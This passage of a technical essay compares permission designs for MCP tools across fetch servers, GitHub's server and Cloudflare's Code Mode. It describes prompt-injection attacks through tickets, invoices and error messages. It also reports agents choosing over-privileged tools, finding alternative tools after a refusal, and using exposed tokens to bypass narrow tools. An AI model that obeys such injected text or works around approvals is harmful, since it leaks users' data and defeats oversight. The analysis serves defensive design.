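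The problem is older than MCP, and PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* treats an MCP server as a web API with the same flaws as any other. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes a recent example from Laravel, a framework for building websites. Chat software accepted a file's address from the user and fetched the file without checking the address. With an agent, an attacker doesn't need access to the chat, because they can put the address in a support ticket if the model follows instructions in the tickets it reads.

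The README of the reference server, *Fetch MCP Server*, warns that the server can access local and internal addresses. In August 2025 Hungerford (2025) proposed that the server block these addresses by default and accept a list of permitted sites. Docker's own fetch tool refuses internal addresses unless an administrator permits them. If there is a list of allowed sites, the tool rejects any other site before sending anything.

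Blocking internal addresses is hard because a web address usually contains a name, which the network translates into a number. An attacker can register a harmless-looking name that leads to an internal machine, and the same number can be written in several ways. Two fetch servers failed to block internal addresses in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail* records that one server's check missed an alternative form of an internal address. *CVE-2026-80347* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a second server that skipped the check because of how the address was written. Neither was the reference server, although the names are easily confused.

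A permitted site can also respond with a redirect, which sends the server to a different URL. *Safe Fetch MCP Server*, the README of a community project, describes a more thorough check. The server resolves the hostname to an IP address, checks that address, connects to exactly that address, and repeats the process for every redirect. Links in a file system need the same remedy, where the server has to check the link's destination and then open exactly what it checked.

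A check on addresses offers little protection if the model can turn it off. yawlabs' *fetch-mcp* blocks internal addresses and checks redirects, but any call can allow internal addresses through the `allow_private_hosts` argument. The argument is meant for developers who need to reach their own machines. A user who approves the tool by name also approves calls with that argument, so an injected instruction could lead the model to use it. The setting belongs in the server's configuration, where the model can't change it.

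### Why reading a page can send data

Web requests come in several types, including GET, which retrieves a page, and POST, which submits data such as an order form. The yawlabs server has a separate tool for each type, so a user can allow `http_get` and keep `http_post` on "ask". This looks like the split between Google's two SQL tools.

The split does not work for privacy. A GET request includes an address, which can contain any text, such as a search term or an order number. The site's owner receives that text and can record it. If an injected instruction gets the agent to request a page whose address includes a customer's details, those details leave the shop even if the page doesn't exist. A host that treats GET as harmless because it changes nothing would run the request without prompting the user.

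A general fetch tool can meet all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta" by itself. It reads pages written by strangers, it can send data to any address, and inside a company network it can often reach private information. If the user also installs the Filesystem server, the private information includes every file in the allowed directories.

A list of permitted sites removes most of the risk, provided that an attacker can't see what those sites receive. The courier's tracking service is probably safe, but adding one large platform where anyone can publish a page may undo the protection, because an attacker can publish a page there and count its visitors.

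The list matters even more when the tool holds a key. Docker's tool can attach fixed headers, including secrets, to every request it makes. Listing only the courier prevents the tool from sending the shop's key to any other public site the model chooses.

### The shop's invoices and parcels

An employee asks the agent to check the amount on invoice 2087 and find out where the parcel is. The quickest setup gives the Filesystem server access to the home directory and adds a general HTTP tool. But the home directory also contains saved passwords, private letters and quite possibly the configuration file with the database credential. If the agent can read that file and can also run commands or open its own database connections, it can reach the secret tokens without `execute_sql`.

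The shop's developer could write a tool that accepts only an invoice number:

```json
{
  "name": "get_invoice",
  "description": "Return one invoice by its number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_number": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_number"]
  }
}
```

The server builds the path, so the model cannot name a file in another folder. A `track_parcel` tool would take a tracking number in the courier's format. The courier's web address and the shop's key would stay in the server, which would refuse redirects to other sites. A tracking number has little room for a customer's details, and only the courier would receive any that were included.

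| Tool | What the model supplies | Reach of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| `read_text_file`, home directory allowed | a path | reading any text file there, including saved credentials |
| `read_text_file`, invoices folder allowed | a path | reading any text file in that folder |
| `get_invoice` | an invoice number | reading any invoice |
| general HTTP tool | an address, headers and sometimes data | reading from and sending to any site or internal service it can reach |
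| `track_parcel` | a tracking number | reading the status of any parcel that the courier lets the shop look up |

For the invoices, the second row may be good enough. It needs only one changed setting, and it permits the same reading as `get_invoice` as long as the path check works and the folder contains only invoices. The custom tool is safer if someone later saves a staff contract in the folder. No equally simple setting limits the general HTTP tool to what `track_parcel` does. Restricting it to the courier's site helps a great deal, but if the tool has the shop's key, the agent might still book or cancel deliveries there.

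Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hostile instructions. If the general file and web-request tools are both on "allow", the agent could read a saved password and send it to a stranger's website without showing the employee a dialog. With only `get_invoice` and `track_parcel`, it could read other invoices and look up parcels, but neither tool would let it send the results to the supplier. If the agent can also send email, it could send the other invoices that way, so the employee should keep the email tool on "ask".

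## GitHub: many narrow tools and how people use them

GitHub hosts code for software teams. Its MCP server offers dozens of tools that each do a particular job, such as reading a file or merging a pull request (a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review first), unlike the general-purpose `execute_sql`. The shop's developer could use the server to let an agent work on the website's code. Per-tool consent should limit an agent better here than on a server with one SQL or shell tool, as long as people use the choices it gives them.

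### The catalogue

GitHub published the server in April 2025, and outside contributors soon added tools for parts of GitHub it did not yet cover. Morrow, who leads the server's development, recalls in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (2026) that the number of tools peaked above 100.

By June 2026 the catalogue was smaller. The README for version 1.4.0 (GitHub, 2026) lists 83 tools in 20 groups, called toolsets, and four more that only GitHub's hosted version of the server offers. By default, the server loads five toolsets with 41 tools. Judging by their descriptions, 25 of these tools only read data.

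| Default toolset | Tools | Tools that only read | A tool that makes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `context` | 3 | 3 | none |
| `repos` | 19 | 13 | `delete_file` |
| `issues` | 8 | 5 | `issue_write` |
| `pull_requests` | 10 | 3 | `merge_pull_request` |
| `users` | 1 | 1 | none |

### What separate tools make possible

In the server's first months, the developer could allow `get_pull_request` and have the host ask before every use of `delete_file`. The agent could then read proposed changes without interrupting the developer. A prompt for `delete_file` is also easy to judge, because the tool's arguments include the repository, the branch and the file's path.

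`delete_file` is still a separate tool, but in October 2025 GitHub (2025) merged `get_pull_request` and five other tools into `pull_request_read`, whose `method` argument selects the operation. Users lose little control by approving the merged tool by name, since all of its methods only read. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) merged several tools that make changes, and some of the resulting tools combine harmless and destructive operations.

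| Tool in version 1.4.0 | What one approval covers |
|---|---|
| `pull_request_read` | nine kinds of reading |
| `issue_write` | creating and updating issues (reports of bugs or tasks) |
| `sub_issue_write` | adding, removing and reordering sub-issues |
| `label_write` | creating, updating and deleting labels |
| `discussion_comment_write` | adding, editing and deleting comments, and marking answers |

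A developer can't use tool names to let the agent create labels but never delete them. A command-line deny rule in Claude Code should block the deletions more reliably than it would block a shell command, because the `method` parameter takes only a few fixed values.

The tools perform narrow actions, but nearly all of them take the repository as an argument. Approving `get_file_contents` therefore covers every file in every repository that the access token can read, including private ones. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that an agent could leak private data through the server, and Morrow accepts the attack as valid.

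Tools also overlap. If the developer allows `create_or_update_file`, the agent can replace a file's contents without calling `delete_file`. The developer could restore the old version from Git, but the prompt meant to protect the file would not have appeared. This can happen without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to proceed when a user refuses a request. To prevent an effect, a user therefore has to consider all the tools that can produce it, which takes some effort with 41 tools.

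### Restrictions in the server's settings

A user can also remove tools from the server, so the host never has to prompt for approval to use them. With the `--read-only` option, the server offers only read-only tools, even if the user has requested a write tool by name. The agent can then read anything the token permits but cannot change anything through this server.

Since December 2025, users have also been able to select individual tools. GitHub (2025) gives the example of someone who needs only `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read`, and would otherwise have had to load two toolsets containing 27 tools in total.

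In January 2026 the server began to adapt its list to the user's credential. According to GitHub (2026), the result depends on the type of credential:

- With a classic access token, the server hides tools whose scopes the token lacks.
- With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses calls that the token doesn't permit.
- With OAuth, the server asks for a missing scope when a call needs it.

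Hiding tools saves space and prevents failed calls, but it adds no protection, because the token would have blocked those calls anyway. A classic token's scopes are also too broad to reproduce the developer's choice. Of the 41 default tools, 37 require the same scope, `repo`, and they include both `pull_request_read` and `delete_file`. A fine-grained token is better because the developer can restrict it to the website's repository.

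Lockdown mode, which users have to turn on themselves, limits the text from strangers that the server returns. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository. In lockdown mode, the server withholds issues, pull requests and comments by people who lack permission to push code. This removes much of the untrusted content in Willison's "lethal trifecta". But the README's list of affected tools doesn't include the ones for reading discussions, where strangers can also post.

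### How many users restrict the server

About 17% of users enabled read-only mode, according to a March 2026 blog post from Model Context Protocol. Morrow gave the same figure a month later. The post thanks Morrow for contributing to the discussions behind it, so the two figures probably come from the same data.

Seventeen percent is low for a restriction that takes one option, but the other 83% weren't necessarily careless. Many of them need the agent to open pull requests or comment on issues, and some may have set permissions for individual tools in their host, which the figure doesn't capture. Users also had to discover GitHub's own setting, because no MCP client offered a general way to filter for read-only tools.

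Morrow gives a more discouraging account of the toolsets, which GitHub introduced so that users could load only the tools they needed. Changing the selection took a small edit to a configuration file, but according to one of the slides, "everyone used the default settings". GitHub then studied which tools people used and shortened the default list. This helped users who had kept the defaults, but the new list still includes `delete_file` and `merge_pull_request` because GitHub chose it for common workflows. A cautious default would have left out the tools that make changes.

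### What people do with permission prompts

If users keep the default tools, the remaining control is the host's permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful user would approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do object when judging the work as a whole.

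Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because approving the dangerous command was always a mistake. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some probably didn't understand the command, and others may not have read it.

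Uninformative prompts contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough, for example because it showed only the name of a script. The sample includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

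People do better when a prompt describes the consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Every prompt explained the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

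Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those deserved a refusal. Still, the clear wording probably helped. This favors narrow tools, because a host can describe "delete this file" more easily than the effects of a script.

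Yan also tested whether people use the kind of choice that narrow tools offer. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so only 26 settled the decision in advance.

This group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. Participants had approved most of the rest when prompted. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. They may have felt that the risk was under control because they had set the rules themselves, but the study did not test that explanation. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after the random assignment had ended, and nothing real was at stake for anyone. Even so, the result is a warning for GitHub's design,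 because users who set most of 41 tools to "ask" still have to judge the calls one at a time.

Many developers instead grant broad permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have told it to stop asking about a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Many users have saved rules that let an interpreter such as Python run any code. Anthropic ignores those rules in auto mode because they are nearly equivalent to approving every shell command.

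### How far calls drift from the first approval

Even a user who reads the first prompt carefully may approve more than they realise. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) collected 50 working sessions from six developers who used VS Code with MCP servers, including GitHub's. Of 1,435 calls, 291 (about one in five) went beyond what the user had approved earlier, for instance by writing to a different project's folder.

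If the developers had chosen "Always Allow" for each tool, none of these calls would have produced a prompt. That follows from how per-tool consent works, so the useful finding is how often calls drifted. Not all of them were harmful, but in one session an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another.

Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that limits the scope of each approval. When a call needs permission, the user can approve it for one file, for a folder or more widely, and the program prompts the user again if a later call goes outside that boundary. On GitHub's server, a similar approval could cover reading files in the website's repository but not in others. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls, but the researchers had labelled the calls using the program's own definition of a boundary, which favours it. It also uses a language model to interpret each call,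 which took 4.7 seconds on average.

They then tested the program with 16 people. Only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With ConLeash, which limits each lasting approval to a boundary, participants made 46.3% of their approval decisions lasting, compared with 13.3% when a lasting approval covered the whole tool. People who want fewer prompts might therefore accept narrower permissions if the host offered them at the right moment, although 16 participants is a very small sample.

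Models are also unreliable at determining how far a user's consent extends. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had acted beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action.

### The costs of narrow tools

Every tool definition takes up part of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. GitHub's agents became less effective and ran out of context sooner as the catalogue grew. GitHub reports that merging its tools for managing projects saved about 23,000 tokens, or 50%, implying around 46,000 before the change. Limiting the default list to common workflows had earlier cut the initial load by about 49%, according to Morrow. A user who loads only three to ten popular tools saves 60–90%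 compared with loading all the default toolsets.

Larger collections can fill most of the window. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's tool definitions came to 140,200 tokens, which is 70% of a 200,000-token window before the user has asked anything. PayPal has more than 2,000 tools, so this is only about 70 tokens for each. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each. A server's developer can therefore save a lot of context by writing shorter definitions, without merging any tools.

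A long list also makes it harder for the model to pick the right tool. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models with lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools, and each model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points between the shortest list and the longest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes.

More tools also take more work to maintain, because the model has to choose among them. Morrow explains that a description written in isolation can lead the model to pick that tool for requests meant for others, so GitHub tests its tools together. Changes to the catalogue can also undo a user's settings. If a developer had told the host to deny `delete_pending_pull_request_review`, the rule would have stopped working when GitHub merged that tool into `pull_request_review_write`, because it doesn't match the new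 name.

Finally, narrow tools produce more prompts. A user who approves each tool once may have to answer 41 prompts for GitHub's default tools, compared with one for a general-purpose tool. A Claude Code rule for names that begin with `get_` helps only a little, because it covers nine of the 25 default reading tools and misses `pull_request_read`.

### Loading tools on demand

Tool search frees most of the context that tool definitions would otherwise take up. The host lets the model search the catalogue and loads only the definitions that match the task. Claude Code had this feature by April 2026, and OpenAI offered something similar to developers. GitHub had built its own version that searched by meaning, but never released it.

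*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a search on 121 MCP tools. The search reduced the tokens used for tool definitions by more than 99% and took less than a tenth of a second. When it returned a single tool, that tool was the right one 92.1% of the time. Otherwise the agent would have to search again or work with the wrong tool, so a host would normally load several candidates.

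Loading too many tools brings back the original problem. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a search returned 100 results instead of 10, even though the larger set nearly always contained what the model needed. It argues that the same applies to tools.

Tool search greatly weakens the case for merging tools. A separate tool for deleting labels uses almost no context if the host loads its definition only when someone wants to delete a label. Morrow expects catalogues of thousands of tools to become normal, which could reverse some earlier decisions to expose fewer. Cloudflare saves context another way, by putting a whole API behind one tool that runs code. Tool search keeps the separate names that per-tool consent relies on, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts or the work of maintaining the tools.

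### Measuring excess privilege

GitHub's server is unusually well documented, and less is known about how much power other servers have. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) collected 2,562 MCP applications from an online directory and searched their code, without running it, for calls to functions that give access to sensitive resources. It found file access that could pose a threat in 613 applications (24%) and memory access in 25 (1%). Access to the network and to system functions, such as running commands, was more common. Less popular applications tended to use more dangerous functions.

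These figures measure what the applications can do, not whether they need to do it. A file server has to open files, so its inclusion in the 613 doesn't mean its access is excessive. To measure excess, researchers have to compare a tool's power with what the task requires.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) makes that comparison for the agent's choice of tool. In its simulated tasks, agents could choose between tools with different levels of privilege, and the less privileged ones were enough to finish the job. Models from many developers often chose a more privileged tool anyway, or switched to one after a temporary failure.

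Telling the model how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios. When the tool descriptions stated each tool's privilege level, the share of unnecessarily powerful choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, which was half the original rate for the model with that drop. Adding irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones.

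This matters for the shop if its server offers both `get_order` and `execute_sql`. When a lookup fails because the database is briefly unavailable, the agent may try `execute_sql` instead, and a saved approval would allow the call. To prevent this, the employee has to deny the general tool or, better, the developer has to leave it out of the server.

Access to the credential can also let an agent bypass the narrow tools. Morrow reports that many MCP users kept long-lived, overly powerful access tokens in plain text where their agents could read them. An agent with a shell could use such a token directly, as the agent at PocketOS did, and avoid both the prompt for `delete_file` and the server's read-only mode.

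## Cloudflare: an entire API behind one execute tool

GitHub's users seldom changed a default list of 41 tools, but Cloudflare would have needed more than 2,500. Cloudflare delivers and protects websites and rents out computing and storage. Its customers' programs manage their accounts through an API, a set of addresses (endpoints) that accept requests. For instance, one endpoint lists a website's firewall rules, and another changes a rule. Cloudflare's MCP server gives an agent access to the whole API through a tool that runs JavaScript. The tool is about as generic as `execute_sql`, but Cloudflare has placed more limits on it than Supabase placed on its original server.

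### Two tools for 2,500 endpoints

Cloudflare began with separate servers for individual products, each with a fixed set of tools. According to Carey, in *Code Mode*, no collection of servers maintained by hand could keep up with the API. The server that replaced them started with two tools. `search` runs code that looks through a description of the API, and `execute` runs code that calls the API. Without their descriptions, the definitions look like this:

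```json
[
  {
    "name": "search",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "code": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["code"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "execute",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "code": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["code"]
    }
  }
]
```

The two schemas are identical, although one tool only reads documentation and the other can change the account. Cloudflare has since added a few small features, such as a tool for searching its developer guides and an optional account number for `execute`.

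Cloudflare compares the space that different designs take up in the model's context window:

| Design | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| one tool per endpoint, full schemas | 2,594 | about 1,170,000 |
| one tool per endpoint, required values only | 2,594 | about 244,000 |
| Code Mode | 2 | about 1,000 |

The first row exceeds most models' context windows, so few people would use that design. Tool search is a closer competitor. Carey objects that somebody has to maintain and test the search function, and that every matched tool still uses tokens. But a full definition averages only about 450 tokens, so ten matches would use around 4,500, and the results of Cloudflare's own `search` also use tokens. The context saving alone is therefore not a strong reason to choose Code Mode over tool search. Its other advantages are that new products need no new tool definitions and that one program can combine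 many requests.

### One task from search to execution

In Carey's example, a user asks the agent to protect a website from DDoS attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many computers. The agent reads in the documentation that it needs certain firewall and DDoS rules. It then calls `search` with a program much like this one:

```js
async () => {
  const found = [];
  for (const path of Object.keys(spec.paths)) {
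    if (!path.includes("rulesets")) continue;
    for (const method of Object.keys(spec.paths[path])) {
      found.push(`${method} ${path}`);
    }
  }
  return found;
}
```

Here `spec` holds the description of the API, which never enters the model's context. Carey's slightly longer version returns ten operations, four that read and six that change something. A second search finds the API's names for the relevant kinds of rules. The agent can now call `execute`:

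```js
async () => {
  const path = `/zones/${zoneId}/rulesets`;
  const reply = await cloudflare.request({ method: "GET", path });
  return reply.result.map(({ name, phase }) => `${name}: ${phase}`);
}
```

The reply shows that the website already has DDoS and firewall rules. One more program fetches both sets of settings, which brings the total to four tool calls.

Both calls to `execute` only read data. To make the DDoS protection more sensitive, the agent would call `execute` again with a program that changes the setting. A user who approved `execute` by name when the agent used it to list the rules would not see a prompt for the change.

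### The case for letting the model write code

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, proposed a similar design for the agent's side of the connection. The agent sees each server as a folder with one code file per tool, and the model writes a program that calls the tools. The model opens only the files it needs, which reduces the token count from 150,000 to 2,000 in Anthropic's example.

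Programs also save tokens on tool results. Suppose a user wants to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it again as an argument. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and the model may make copying mistakes. A program passes the transcript directly from one tool to the other.

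This can also protect privacy. A program could count the shop's late orders without showing the model any addresses. If the model needs to see the records, Anthropic suggests that the MCP client replace personal details with placeholders and restore them when the program passes the data to another tool. Malicious instructions in a support ticket also can't influence the model if only the program reads the ticket, but they can once the program returns the ticket's text.

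In Anthropic's design, the tools keep their names and the client handles the calls inside the program, so a host could still apply separate settings to `get_order` and `refund_order`. Anthropic does not propose this. It discusses safety mainly in terms of sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which it counts among the drawbacks. Cloudflare instead runs the program on its own side, so the user's host handles one call to `execute` and none of the requests the program makes.

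The programmer Armin Ronacher had made a more radical proposal that August. *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* (Ronacher, 2025) describes a server whose only tool runs any Python code and keeps variables between calls. The server uses the Python library pexpect to control other interactive programs. The library has 36 functions, and even a simple login needs three of them in sequence, so giving each function its own tool would be awkward. Models can already use both Python and pexpect, so the tool needs only a short description.

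Code can also be reused. Ronacher had an agent find the bugs in a crashing program, which took about 45 seconds and seven tool calls. The agent then saved its steps as a script that repeated the session in under five seconds and that a person could run without MCP. In *Tools: Code Is All You Need*, a post from the previous month, he had argued that a script is also easier to trust because a person can review the method once and then run it hundreds of times.

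Ronacher concedes that a tool like this might remove "some of the remaining safety" but doubts that it makes things dramatically worse, since coding agents already write code and run it as tests. He is right about a developer who has already allowed the agent to use a shell, because the Python tool adds almost nothing to what that agent can do. But the argument fails for the shop's employee, whose agent has no shell, because an unconfined Python tool would open up everything the employee's account can access. By December, according to *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts* (2025), Ronacher was replacing MCP servers with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts. An agent normally runs these scripts in its shell, where the host's command rules apply.

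An independent comparison supports the efficiency argument. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, tested agents on 34 tasks across ten MCP servers, with either ordinary tool calls or code. The agents that wrote code consistently needed less time and fewer tokens, and usually took one turn where the others often took dozens. Language models judged the quality of the results to be about the same, except on some three-server tasks. In those tasks, the program sometimes left out a case that an agent working step by step could have handled when it came up.

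### Where the limits moved

When connecting Cloudflare's server, a user chooses the agent's permissions on a Cloudflare page, and the server receives a token limited to those permissions. If the user grants only read access to DNS records, which direct visitors from a website's name to its servers, no program using that token can change a firewall rule. Like the `support_reader` role in the shop's database, the restricted token shrinks *P*, the set of effects that the credential permits.

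The sandbox provides another limit. Each program runs without files or environment variables, and by default it can reach the network only through a request function. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* explains this function to developers who want to offer their own API in the same way. The program supplies a method and a path, and a callback in the server, outside the sandbox, adds the token and sends the request to a fixed site. The program never has access to the token, so it can't pass it on. It also can't find a token in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did, because the sandbox has no files.

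The sandbox does not restrict what a program does through the API. Felendler and colleagues demonstrated four attacks using data from a malicious server and concluded that sandboxing alone is insufficient, because several of the attacks did not need to escape the sandbox. In one attack, instructions in an error message led the agent to rewrite its program so that it also created an administrator account.

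The researchers consider that attack exclusive to code execution, which seems too strong, since agents that make ordinary tool calls also read error messages. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a list of notes that ended with an instruction to delete another note, in one version worded as a tool error. Across all versions, four of the five inexpensive models they tested deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs. Code does make a difference to the permission prompt, though, because a user who allows `execute` can't keep the creation of administrators on "ask", as they could if it were a separate tool.

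Cloudflare's permissions are also rather coarse. For tokens that users create by hand, Cloudflare's *Create an API token* explains that most permission groups offer "Read" or "Edit", and that "Edit" includes deleting. A user who wants the agent to correct DNS records therefore has to let it delete them too. Cloudflare also lists a permission to edit the user's API tokens, which might let an agent loosen its own limits.

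### What approving `execute` covers

Suppose the shop's developer connects the server with permission to edit DNS records. The agent first calls `execute` to list them, and the developer approves the tool by name. The agent can now delete every record without another prompt, which would make the shop's website unreachable. If the developer denies `execute`, the agent can search the documentation but can't do anything in the account.

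If the tool is set to "ask", the user has to read a JavaScript program before each call, and even a user who understands the program may not be able to tell what it will change. If the program fetches all the records and deletes those that look unused, the prompt can't show which ones it will delete, because the program hasn't fetched the list yet.

Cloudflare's second function for developers, `codeMcpServer()`, turns an existing MCP server into a single `code` tool. If the developer used it on the shop's three narrow tools, the employee would have three possible settings instead of 27 combinations. The agent still couldn't reach the secret tokens, because a program can only call `get_order`, `list_tickets` and `refund_order`. But an employee who allowed `code` for lookups would also allow refunds.

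Cloudflare's own server has a setting that registers one tool per endpoint, with names such as `get_workers_scripts` and `post_d1_database`, according to Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a copy of the server's README. These tools take up about 244,000 tokens unless the host loads them on demand, and Cloudflare recommends the setting only for combining the server with another system that runs code. A user is unlikely to choose between "allow", "ask" and "deny" 2,500 times, and would more likely write one rule for every name that begins with `get_`, which judges each operation by its HTTP method.

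### Asking for approval inside the server

Cloudflare's guide warns that `openApiMcpServer()`, which publishes a large API through `search` and `execute`, "does not provide durable approval for each request inside `execute`". A durable approval can wait hours for the user's decision, even if the server stops in the meantime. The guide gives a similar warning about `codeMcpServer()`. Developers who want approval for individual operations have to enforce it themselves before anything changes, either in the request callback or in the wrapped tools' code.

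Suppose the shop publishes an orders API this way. The agent may read orders freely, but an employee has to approve each deletion. The callback could look like this:

```js
request: async (options) => {
  if (options.method === "GET") {
    return callApi(options);
  }
  if (options.method === "DELETE") {
    if (await approvals.use(options)) {
      return callApi(options);
    }
    await approvals.ask(options);
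    throw new Error("An employee must approve this deletion first.");
  }
  throw new Error("This server does not accept this kind of request.");
}
```

The developer still has to write `callApi`, which adds the token and sends the request, and `approvals`, a record the shop keeps outside the sandbox. `approvals.ask` puts the request on a web page for employees. `approvals.use` looks for an approval of exactly this request and deletes that approval, so each one works only once.

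An employee asks the agent to remove a duplicate order. The agent's program reads orders 1042 and 1043, finds that they match and tries to delete the second. The callback blocks the request, and the approval page shows `DELETE /orders/1043`. This is much easier to judge than the program because it shows the actual order number. After the employee approves, the agent runs the program again and the order is deleted. If the model wrote a program that ignored the error from the blocked request, the order would still not be deleted.

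The shop collects the answer on its own page, so this check works with any host. Few developers build such a check. Yao and colleagues sampled servers from MCP's official registry and estimated that only 0.5% of destructive tools refuse to run until a person has answered.

The weak point of the callback is that it trusts the HTTP method, and APIs don't use methods consistently. Cloudflare's own API shows this in Workers KV, a service that stores values under names called keys:

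| Operation | Method |
|---|---|
| read up to 100 values | POST |
| delete up to 10,000 values | POST |
| write many values | PUT |
| delete a whole store | DELETE |

The limits come from Cloudflare's *Get multiple key-value pairs* and *Delete multiple key-value pairs*. A callback that stopped only DELETE requests would let an agent delete 10,000 values with a single POST. If it stopped every POST as well, it would interrupt harmless reads, including queries to Cloudflare's analytics. A PUT request may overwrite a value that nobody can recover, and a GET request is harmless only if the agent is allowed to see everything it returns.

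The developer should therefore list the operations that need no approval, by method and path, and stop everything else. Writing this list is quick for the shop's orders but a lot of work for 2,500 endpoints.

Attaching approval to a named operation can help here too, as in Cloudflare's *Use an OpenAPI service with Code Mode*. In its example, also an orders API, the developer lets `get_order` run freely and requires approval for `create_order`. But the program also gets a general `request()` method for operations missing from the API's description, and the example doesn't require approval for that method. A developer who copies the example should check that `request()` can't also create orders.

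The shop's callback has another problem if a program deletes two orders. After the first approval, the program deletes the first order and stops at the second. After the second approval, it restarts and tries to delete the first order again, unless the model rewrites the program.

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a runtime that avoids this by keeping a log. When a program reaches a protected operation, the runtime saves the operation with its arguments and ends the run. Once the user approves, the runtime runs the same program again but supplies the recorded results of every call that already succeeded, so only the approved call and the steps after it actually take place.

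For this to work, the program has to make the same calls in the same order each time. If its choices depend on the clock or a random number, the order may change, and the runtime then stops with an error. Rejecting an operation doesn't undo the ones before it. The runtime can reverse an operation only if the developer has written code to undo it, such as the function in Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* that deletes a newly created note. Cloudflare still calls Code Mode experimental.

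MCP servers have been able to call this runtime directly since July, according to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK reduces MCP schema conversion* (2026). The developer still has to connect it and build a page where people can answer.

### Permission at connection or during the task

A scope's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the host. Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Only six of those 32 show the user a confirmation request that a server sends through MCP. On the other 26, the token's scope may be the only limit that works without extra effort from the developer. Closed-source applications such as Claude Code do better. When the researchers added seven of them, the share of application and destructive-tool pairs without enforced approval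 fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

A scope also avoids tiring the user with repeated questions, but the user has to choose it before knowing what the task will need. Li and colleagues contrast agents with phones and home devices, where designers can often determine the necessary permissions in advance. An agent picks its tools as it goes, so the user may grant too little for it to finish the task or far more than the task requires.

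Cloudflare's server reduces this problem because, like GitHub's, it can request a missing permission during the task. A user can therefore start with read access and grant more when the agent needs it. But the new permission isn't limited to that task, so later programs can use it too.

Scopes also do not limit how many actions an agent can take. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine a Cloudflare employee whose agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon because of a vague instruction, all of which the employee had permission to close.

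Cloudflare's own staff use agents with 27 internal MCP servers. In addition to scopes, the company controls these agents by assigning each tool a risk level on the server. It decided not to depend on confirmation prompts in the client, because clients differ and users can turn the prompts off. An agent can read a proposed code change and comment on it, but the server blocks `merge_mr`, which merges the change and typically starts a deployment. The server can block only merging because merging has its own tool. A single `execute` tool would have needed one risk level for reading, commenting and merging. Cloudflare uses separate tools to control its employees' agents, but recommends the single-tool design to customers who want to manage their accounts.

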